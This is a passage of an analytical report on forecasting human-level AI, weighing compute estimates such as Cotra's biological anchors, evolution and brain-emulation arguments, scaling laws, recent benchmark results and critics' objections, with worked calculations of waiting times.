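If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, premise 3 was already true in 2020 for running a human-level mind. No such machine existed because nobody had the program. Engineers now mostly produce AI programs by training, which takes far more computation than running the result because the system has to run many times. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

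A human lifetime suggests one guess at the training compute for human-level AI. A person learns most adult skills within about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s throughout, the total is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, a tenth of the estimate for a human lifetime. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, or 20 lifetimes. The largest training run that the research group Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 lifetimes. Neither GPT-4 nor the later models, trained with up to 25 times as much computation, could do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do.

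These results refute the rule that human-level AI arrives once training uses as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. The rule fails even if we raise the brain's speed from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to 10¹⁷, the top of the range from Carlsmith's synapse count. A lifetime then comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest training run used five times that. But at Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10³⁰ FLOP, still 2,000 times more than that run used.

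A lifetime's computation, 10²⁴ FLOP, might still be enough for a method that learned as efficiently as a child. A child starts with brain structure that evolution supplied and learns by acting in the world, whereas a language model starts from random numbers and learns mostly from text. Present methods might also succeed, given much more computation than they have had so far.

### Cotra's biological anchors

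Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, combined several such comparisons in a 2020 draft report. AXRP's interview with her, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), describes the result as a probabilistic model of when powerful AI might appear. She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which overlaps with human-level AI but is not the same as it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out her six "biological anchors", which are estimates of the computation required, based on the brain, a human life or evolution.

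Cotra's median for her lifetime anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP, 10,000 times the unadjusted figure of 10²⁴, which allows for machines that learn much less efficiently than children.

For her neural-network anchors, she supposed that a transformative model would need about as much computation to run as a brain does. She then estimated its training from how much data networks of different sizes need. In simplified form,

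training compute = FLOP/s to run the model × seconds per example × number of examples.

In round numbers, multiplying 10¹⁶ FLOP/s by 100 seconds and 10¹³ examples gives 10³¹ FLOP. The 100 seconds is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model has to work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A computer can check a guess at the next word immediately, but it may take a year to find out whether a business plan was good. Cotra used short, medium and long horizons, and each step up multiplies the total by a thousand or more.

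The genome anchor treats evolution as a slow process of training. The assumed network has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes (under a billion), but it gets feedback very slowly, because natural selection acts on a genome over a whole life. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. If 10²¹ tiny animals each performed 10⁴ FLOP/s for a billion years (3 × 10¹⁶ seconds), the total would be about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to Cotra's estimate.

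| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Training compute with 2020 methods (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Neural network, feedback in seconds or minutes | 20% | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |
| Neural network, feedback in hours or days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Neural network, feedback in months or years | 15% | 10³⁸ FLOP |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these are much too low. Added from the top of the table, the weights pass 50% at the medium-horizon network, so her median requirement was around 10³⁴ FLOP. She then projected spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms to estimate when somebody could afford that much computing. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she revised it to 2040.

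### Whether biology can tell engineers anything

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI and its dangers since the 1990s, rejected the whole method. He argued that the brain runs on 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. He thought they use computation just as differently, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about it. In his view, the amount of computation engineers need falls as they learn more about building minds, and nothing about the brain shows how quickly it will fall.

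Yudkowsky therefore thought that forecasts based on anchors, including Cotra's, would probably give dates that were too late. He expected that by 2040 researchers would have found some method that needed less computing power and that Cotra had not accounted for.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors mainly as a rough outer limit. If engineers find methods that need less computing power, human-level AI will come sooner and the limit will still hold. This is a good defence of using the model modestly, but not of treating 2050 as a best guess. The evolution anchor is also less safe as a limit than it looks. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* argues that anyone who reran evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings as well as their nervous systems, which could take a great deal of computing power.

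Scott Alexander returned to the dispute in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come mainly from computing power and that researchers could measure it. He blames most of her error on her estimate of how fast algorithms improve. John Crox put newer growth rates from Epoch AI into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, which moved its median forecast from 2043 to 2030. Sarma and colleagues also report that models of this kind now centre on the 2030s, and they recommend that independent groups test them.

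Alexander also thinks the strangest anchors did little harm to the forecast, because the high and low ones cancel out. The forecast barely changes if he keeps only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He says no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared, but he thinks Yudkowsky was right that the date would probably be earlier than 2050.

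*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) answers that averaging helps only if the process behind the guesses is sound. Over 90% of the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, and it is hard to see why the number of worms should affect how much computation engineers need. If an economist's forecast gave a tenth of its weight to the Second Coming and another tenth to visiting aliens, few people would trust the rest just because the two extremes cancelled out. This seems right to me as a point about evidence, because removing an extreme guess from each end will usually leave an average near the middle, whether or not the middle guess is any good.

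The same post disputes Alexander's claim that the paradigm has not changed. It estimates that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, only two or three times as much as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of GPT took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Part of GPT-5's improvement came from letting models compute for longer when they answer. One commenter replied that this soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training compute for long. Still, a forecasting model that counts only training compute misses such gains.

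Evidence about the horizon lengths is ambiguous too. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take skilled people. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because models have progressed from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of hours. But Cotra's horizon describes how quickly a model gets feedback during training. Companies train language models largely by having them predict the next piece of text, with immediate feedback, and these models now complete tasks that take people hours. This is some reason to think long tasks don't always require slow, compute-intensive training, which favours the lower anchors.

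Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against any claim that engineers will need the same amount of computation as biology did. The anchors still have a more limited use in checking whether a particular brute-force method could ever be affordable. That depends as much on the supply of computing power as on how much the method requires.

### How long the supply can keep growing

The largest training runs grew five-thousandfold, from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, or a little over five times a year. Astral Codex Ten gives a lower rate, 3.6 times a year, which Crox based on Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. In both cases, training runs grow because companies spend more on chips, get more computation per dollar, and train for longer.

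If such growth could continue, training runs would reach even the evolution anchor, about 14 powers of ten above the largest run, in about 20 years at five times a year, or 26 years at 3.6 times. Astral Codex Ten puts the anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹, but this ten-thousandfold difference would add only about six or seven years.

Rerunning evolution neuron by neuron on digital chips would take too much electricity to be possible with anything like present technology. An ideal computer at the limit of 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s on 20 watts would need about 3 × 10²⁰ joules to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is more than two years of the world's electricity. Carlsmith lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for circuits that erase as much information as current designs do, and at that rate the job would take roughly 2,000 years of the world's electricity. Anyone who wants to use evolution as a method will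 have to find a version that needs far less computation.

Cost puts a much lower limit on training compute. Suppose computing keeps getting ten times cheaper every five years, or about 1.6 times a year, and training runs get no longer. Spending would then have to grow about tenfold every two years for training compute to grow fivefold a year. If a leading run cost $500 million in 2025 (an assumed figure), one in 2031 would cost $500 billion and use roughly 10³¹ FLOP, enough for Cotra's short-horizon network. By about 2036, a single run would cost as much as the world produces in a year and still fall short of her medium-horizon estimate.

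Companies might run out of power or chips before they run out of money. If a leading training run drew 100 megawatts in 2025 and chips became more energy-efficient as fast as they became cheaper, a run in 2031 would draw 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. Performing 10³¹ FLOP in four months would take about a billion chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, or a hundred million chips ten times as fast. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, even for a company that has the money.

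The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue, since even absurd methods become affordable if growth never ends. Alexander answered that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. His answer is reasonable for the lower anchors, which companies might reach within a decade, but nostalgebraist's argument is stronger for the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

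Premise 3 is therefore secure for running a human-level mind if Carlsmith's estimate is about right, and plausible for training one if that takes no more than about 10³¹ FLOP. If training takes more, the date depends on cheaper chips and better methods. Once spending can no longer grow, each tenfold increase in raw computing power would take about five years, compared with about 17 months at the recent pace. A forecaster who relies on computing power should therefore give human-level AI a higher probability of arriving in each year before spending levels off than in each year after, and allow for a long wait if it hasn't arrived by then.

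## Whether computing power can stand in for understanding

Premise 4 is that, given enough computation, some brute-force method will find or copy the design of a human-level mind. Engineers could try to rerun evolution, copy a human brain, or train a large network. Rerunning evolution takes too much computation and nobody yet knows how to copy a brain, so the premise now depends almost entirely on training. The evidence that training works has become much stronger since 2025, although most of it comes from tasks that a computer can grade.

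### Evolving intelligence

Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced the human brain. Moravec thought this should give engineers confidence, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments from this fact. The first is that evolution's success shows intelligence can't be extremely hard to produce, so engineers will probably manage it somehow. The second is that engineers could run a search like evolution's on fast computers, varying programs and keeping the ones that perform best.

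The argument about difficulty also needs a premise about how good engineers are, which evidence from biology can't establish. If researchers are very good at finding new tricks, they might solve even problems that evolution would almost never solve, and then the example of evolution adds nothing to the argument. The argument about search relies on computing power instead, so it would support premise 4 directly if anyone had enough to run the search.

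To estimate the computation needed to simulate evolution, Shulman and Bostrom start from the number of neurons alive at any time, about 10²⁵, most of them in insects. The simplest simulation they consider uses one FLOP/s per neuron. Simulating a billion years of evolution this way would take about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is close to Cotra's evolution anchor. The most detailed kind of simulation would take about 10¹⁰ times as much.

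Engineers could produce intelligence more efficiently than nature did. Much of natural selection went into traits a computer doesn't need, such as cell chemistry and defences against parasites, and in many environments a cleverer brain was a net disadvantage to an animal. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that engineers would have to imitate the natural world in detail, since an artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly. But they can't say whether such savings would reduce the computation needed by 5 powers of ten, or 10, or 25, and that range is too wide to base a forecast on. If the reduction were 5 powers of ten, the job would still be about six billion times as large as the largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025. If it were 25, a single modern chip could finish the job in half a minute.

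Few researchers seem to be counting on artificial evolution. When the main professional association of AI researchers surveyed its community (AAAI, 2025), 35% of those who answered the questions on embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the world through a body, thought artificial evolution was a promising way to build it.

Both evolutionary arguments also assume that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve. The existence of people doesn't prove this, because of what Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced intelligence, everyone who wondered about the question would live on a planet where it had happened.

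Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's existence is evidence for theories on which many observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred after tails, so self-sampling alone gives heads a probability of 100/101. Adding self-indication makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you consider your room number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two effects cancel, so heads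 and tails are equally likely.

On the self-sampling view, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how hard it was, but on the self-indication view it is strong evidence that it was easy, because easy evolution would produce vastly more observers. In the example of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the self-indication correction favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh any fossil or genetic evidence against it. That is hard to accept as a finding about biology. The same rule implies that anyone who sees even the slightest chance that the universe contains infinitely many people like them should be certain that it does.

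Other animals provide evidence that we can use without choosing between these views. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to develop good memories, visual communication and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The selection effect guarantees only that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, not in separate lines such as those of octopuses and crows. So evolving memory, learning and tool use from simple nervous systems probably wasn't extraordinarily hard.

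This leaves several steps that could have required extreme luck. The wormlike ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once. An octopus brain might also be a dead end, just as a chess program can beat every human player but be useless for anything else. No other living species has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented that by taking over the niche.

The Earth's history limits how many lucky steps there can have been. Suppose intelligence required *n* steps in a fixed order, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the chance that they have all happened by a given date is proportional to that date raised to the power *n*. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven steps, the share of successful planets that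 finish as early as ours is therefore about

(4.5 ÷ 5.6)⁷ ≈ 0.21.

With a hundred steps, the probability would be less than one in a billion. The dates are consistent with a handful of very lucky steps, but not with hundreds. In the same model, very likely at most one such step happened in the 6 million years since our line separated from the chimpanzees'.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't refute it, which seems fair. The argument still gives some reason to think that a search for human-level AI could succeed, but almost no reason to think that an evolutionary search would be feasible within decades.

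### Copying a brain

Copying a brain would avoid the search. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes a procedure in which technicians scan a human brain, software translates the images into a model of the brain's cells and connections, and a computer runs the model. If the copy is good enough, it behaves much as the original would.

Brain emulation is attractive for premise 4 because engineers might not need to know why the brain works. A programmer can write an emulator that runs an old computer's programs on a modern one by copying how the old processor handled data, without understanding every program. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a brain emulation similarly needs a list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each one affects its neighbours. Intelligence should then emerge from the simulation even if nobody can explain it.

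Copying a brain this way works only if there is a level below which small details don't affect the brain's larger behaviour, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers have this property, since the exact voltage on a wire doesn't matter as long as it counts as a 0 or a 1, but turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies change the large ones. Most of the experts at their 2007 workshop expected the right level for the brain to lie somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two thought a coarser model would do, and two thought early emulations might have to include details of proteins.

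The first practical difficulty is the size of the scan. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the workshop agreed on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. At that resolution, one cubic millimetre contains 8 × 10¹⁴ points. A brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres contains about 10²¹ points, so at one byte per point the raw images would fill about a billion one-terabyte disks. Technicians would also have to cut the brain into pieces without losing track of any fibre that crosses a cut.

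Brain mapping has made progress. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million synapses. The team had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of those neurons while the mouse was alive. A human brain is over a million times larger than that sample.

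Simulations have also grown. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners announced a model of a mouse's entire cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They built it from general data about cell types and how they connect, without scanning every connection in one animal. Supercomputers can therefore handle networks of that size, but nobody has shown that the model can do what a mouse does.

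Translation, the middle step, is the least advanced. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but building a working model also requires knowing how strongly each connection acts, how the cell responds, and how both change with learning. Nobody has yet faithfully simulated the worm *C. elegans*, even though its wiring is fully mapped. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves accept that emulation requires some understanding of function, because otherwise nobody would know which features to record or how to test the copy. So instead of a theory of intelligence, this method requires detailed knowledge of neurons that people don't have yet.

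A forecaster can still take brain emulation seriously over a longer period. Sandberg (2014) simulated many futures in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, varying the assumptions about computing power, funding, scanning and neuroscience. He found a significant chance of success before 2064 if the method is feasible at all. Emulation therefore gives some support to forecasts of human-level AI within fifty years, but almost none to forecasts of it within ten.

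### Training large networks

Engineers who train a network choose its general structure and a measure of success, supply examples, and let a computer find the billions of numbers that make the network perform well. They don't have to write down how to recognize a face or translate a sentence. The best-known defence of this approach is by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

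Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and simpler methods that can use much more computation overtake these programs. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, a program succeeded at Go through search and learning from games it played against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods had begun to beat programs built on facts about words and the human vocal tract in the 1970s. Sutton attributes this pattern to people designing methods as if computing power were fixed, when it keeps getting cheaper.

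These are strong examples, but they show only that search and learning beat hand-written knowledge on tasks with a clear goal. New ideas also mattered more than Sutton allows. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *The Bitter Lesson, an article about compute vs human* objects to his account of Go. The winning programs used new ways to judge positions, rather than just running the chess method on a bigger computer. They first did this by playing out many random games and later with neural networks, which also guided the search toward promising moves. Without these methods, the programs might have played much worse, even with far more computing power.

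For language models, researchers have measured what extra computation buys. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of a word, and learns to predict the next one. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 such models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a formula to their errors:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28.

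*N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it is trained on. *L*, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Formulas like this are called scaling laws. The last two terms are power laws, so each tenfold increase in *N* or *D* divides its term by a fixed amount. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, because nobody can predict every word of a text.

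DeepMind's own Chinchilla model had 7 × 10¹⁰ adjustable numbers and read 1.4 × 10¹² tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94.

Making both quantities ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16%. Researchers at Epoch AI later re-estimated the constants and got somewhat different values, but the curve has the same shape.

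A scaling law lets a company predict how much a larger training run will reduce a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, but not what the model will then be able to do. Suppose that one token in 10,000 decides whether a long argument is right, and that a better model raises its chance of choosing that token correctly from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only ln 9 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.0002, which would be easy to miss even though the model is far more useful. The loss could also fall by much more because the model has learned the style of legal contracts, without any gain in reasoning. The scaling law also applies only to text like the text the models were trained on. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether better prediction leads to general ability.

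### What recent models can do

METR has tried to put very different tasks on one scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on tasks drawn mainly from software, machine learning and computer security, then gave the same tasks to AI systems. For each system they fitted a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where *t* is the time a person takes and *k* is how quickly success declines on longer tasks. At *t* = *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the system's 50% time horizon. The system itself may finish much sooner than that.

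METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon has therefore grown at least 250-fold in about three years, on tasks that take people from minutes to a couple of days.

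A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, though, and the horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, a system with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about five hours at 80% and only 14 minutes at 99%. In METR's first study, the 80% horizon was even shorter than a constant failure rate would predict, at about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The tasks also came with clear instructions and mostly with automatic scoring, both of which long office projects often lack.

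Epoch AI's FrontierMath tests AI systems on original problems written by mathematicians, with answers a computer can check. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, are research-level. The best system solved about 5% of the 50 original Tier 4 problems when Epoch AI introduced them in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Solving difficult math problems is no longer an example of what these models can't do. But the test supplies the problems and requires only a final answer, so it leaves out much of a mathematician's work, such as deciding which problems are worth solving.

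ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation checked that at least two people had solved each puzzle in two attempts or fewer. It designed the puzzles to depend as little as possible on knowledge, so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering similar answers. Leading models scored in the low single digits when the test appeared in March 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. The gain is evidence of flexible reasoning with unfamiliar rules, although developers had a year to practise on puzzles of the same format. The foundation has since replaced the puzzles with interactive games in ARC-AGI-3.

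These results are hard to explain as memorization or as progress in a single skill. They support the claim that training with enough computation produces broad abilities. But a program can mark almost everything in these tests, which weakens them as evidence about human-level AI. Companies can train models directly on work that can be marked this way, so scores on it should improve sooner than performance on work that needs human judgement to assess.

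### The critics' objections

In March 2025, 76% of AI researchers in a large AAAI survey thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The question was about whether one method would succeed without new ideas, so researchers who doubted it could still believe that human-level AI will arrive soon by another method.

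The figure also depends on what people took "current approaches" to mean. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), a collection of similar arguments, defines "current methods" as techniques that people already know, with no "qualitatively new ideas". That definition includes reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily to improve reasoning. A respondent who was thinking only of larger text-predicting models might have given the same answer for a different reason, and might since have proved right about that narrower question.

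Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so news accounts of "76% of 475 researchers" may overstate how many people the percentage represents. The survey is still good evidence that doubt was common among academic researchers in early 2025, before most of the results above.

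Many respondents to the AAAI survey thought that AI needs symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority didn't think neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence. In AAAI's figures, 61.8% of those who answered said symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system for it to reach human-level reasoning. It isn't obvious what half of a system would mean here, because a neural network that writes a program, runs it and reads the result already uses symbolic tools, even though its designers didn't build logic into the network.

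Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for such a combination since long before language models became popular. One of his examples is a network that learns to repeat binary numbers. If it is trained only on even numbers, which always end in 0, it fails on odd numbers because it has never had to produce a 1 in the last position, whereas a child would see the rule at once. Marcus concludes that networks learn patterns among their examples and generalize badly beyond them. In 2022 he published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

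That title was wrong as a forecast. Models have since solved research-level problems and inferred the rules of puzzles designed to be new to them. His point about generalization has held up better, because nobody can say in advance which unfamiliar tasks a trained network will fail. A person who can do a hard version of a task can almost always do the easy one, but users have learned not to assume this of AI systems.

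Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the neural networks used in image recognition, has a mathematical objection to models that write one token at a time. If each token has a small chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has no errors about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens less than once in 20,000 attempts. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that a model can't notice and correct a mistake. Current systems run their programs, read the error messages and try again. They now complete tasks that take people hours, which often require tens of thousands of tokens, so the objection doesn't show that long tasks are out of reach. Errors still accumulate, as shown by the gap between METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates.

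LeCun's other main objection concerns what text leaves out. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about two million bytes a second reach the brain from the eyes. This makes

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

about as much as the largest collections of text used in training, which no one could read in a thousand lifetimes. He infers that machines must learn how the world works from video and action, by predicting the consequences of events in a simplified internal model. The embodied AI chapter of the AAAI report makes a related point. Much common sense is too obvious for anyone to write down, and a system that only watches can learn that two things go together without learning which causes the other.

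LeCun's objection holds for robots and for any work that requires physical skill. But this report defines human-level AI in terms of intellectual work, where text and computer screens contain much more of what a worker needs. An accountant or a programmer rarely has to know how a glass falls off a table. If this kind of common sense turns out to matter for judgement in general, the objection will apply to office work too, but results so far suggest that models can do a surprising amount without it.

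Hassabis lists continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the things AGI still needs. The Decoder's account of the AAAI report also names continuous learning, along with long-term planning and an understanding of the real world. A model's internal numbers normally stay fixed once training ends. It can keep notes and reread them, but after a year in a job it hasn't acquired skill the way a new employee would. Engineers can retrain it, but that is slow and can damage what it had already learned.

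Longer time horizons show clear progress on planning. Longer inputs and stored notes have improved memory, at least for looking things up. Continual learning and reliability remain mostly unsolved. Neither gap proves that training can't produce human-level AI, because more computation or modest changes might close both. But if continual learning requires a new idea, predicting when it will be solved means predicting an invention, and computing power helps much less with that.

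### How far training is brute force

Training replaces a theory of intelligence with computation, which makes it a brute-force method in the sense of premise 4. It also relies heavily on what people have written. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 × 10¹² tokens, or about a trillion words, which would take a person about 8,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleeping. The people who wrote those words had already observed the world, found out what is true and explained it to one another. Evolution had no such text to draw on, so the success of language models is weak evidence about whether blind search could produce a mind from nothing.

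It isn't clear that language models follow Sutton's lesson. Sutton wants systems that can discover as people do, rather than systems that contain what people have discovered. Language models got human knowledge from human writing, even though engineers didn't put it in by hand. Learning by trial and error is closer to what he wants, because a system can then find solutions that no text contains. Companies increasingly train models this way on mathematics and programming, though people still choose the problems and decide what counts as success.

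Human design matters too. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) points out that even when learning methods were most dominant, researchers did better by picking a suitable structure for each problem, such as transformers for language and convolutional networks for vision. Transformers have since become common in vision as well, which suggests that engineers need fewer special designs than they once did. The same passage suggested that deep learning's dominance might be ending, but five years later it hasn't ended. Still, somebody had to invent the transformer, and nobody knows how much more computation the older networks would have needed to achieve the same results.

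Training has shown that computation can turn human examples and checkable goals into broad ability without anyone understanding how the resulting network works. This is a weaker claim than premise 4, but such ability may be enough for most intellectual work. The claim is least secure for work with few written examples and slow or disputed results, such as running a company or choosing a direction for research. Whether this method can produce human-level AI therefore depends on whether the skills models learn from text, mathematics and programming carry over to work that nobody can check quickly.

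## Whether better algorithms could bring the date forward

Researchers can get more out of the same chips by finding better methods. Most of this algorithmic progress is incremental, such as cleaning the training data, picking a better size for the network, or slightly changing how the network adjusts its internal numbers. Each change saves some computation, and the savings multiply. Forecasters can estimate the average rate of improvement and project it forward, much as they do with the price of chips.

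Occasionally a single idea saves a lot of computation. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did this after 2017, when it began to replace networks that had to process text one word at a time. If human-level AI would eventually arrive without another such idea, the chance of finding one can only bring the expected date forward.

An idea that human-level AI can't do without has the opposite effect. Suppose that no amount of computation will let a model keep learning on the job, and that somebody first has to invent a way to do it. Suppose also that the chips will be ready in 12 years and that researchers have a 5% chance of finding the idea in any given year. The chance that they find it within 12 years is

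1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

If human-level AI needs one breakthrough, a forecaster who was almost sure of it within 12 years should give it slightly less than even odds. If it needs two, and finding one doesn't affect the odds of finding the other, the chance falls to 21%. About half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, which is a reason to expect a later and less certain date.

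### Effective compute and the waiting time

Forecasters combine chips and methods in a quantity called effective compute:

E = C × A.

*C* is the training compute in FLOP. *A* is the efficiency of the methods relative to those of a base year, for which *A* is 1. If 2027 methods need a ninth of the computation that 2025 methods needed for the same result, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027 is equivalent to one of 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP using 2025 methods.

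The scaling law that DeepMind fitted for its Chinchilla paper gives a real example. Under this law, a model with 280 billion adjustable numbers trained on 300 billion tokens reaches a loss of about 1.99, which takes about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. A model with only 16 billion adjustable numbers reaches the same loss when trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Better balancing the size of the network and the amount of text therefore multiplies *A* by almost four, without new hardware.

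If training compute grows by a factor *c* each year and efficiency by a factor *a*, effective compute grows by *c* × *a*. After *t* years it has grown by (*c* × *a*)^*t*. Setting this equal to the growth still needed and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

t = log(required ÷ current) ÷ (log c + log a).

Take the evolution anchor as the requirement with the methods of 2025. It lies 14.3 powers of ten above the largest training run of that time. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods stay the same, the wait is

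14.3 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 20 years.

If methods also become three times as efficient each year, the wait is

14.3 ÷ (0.70 + 0.48) ≈ 12 years.

A breakthrough that makes training a hundred times more efficient shrinks the gap between the computing power available and the amount needed for human-level AI by a factor of 100. How many years that saves depends on how fast everything else is improving.

| Growth in training compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait, in years | Wait after a 100-fold breakthrough now |
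|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | None | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| 5x a year | 3x | 12.2 | 10.5 |
| 5x a year | 6x | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| 10x in five years | None | 71.5 | 61.5 |
| 10x in five years | 3x | 21.1 | 18.2 |

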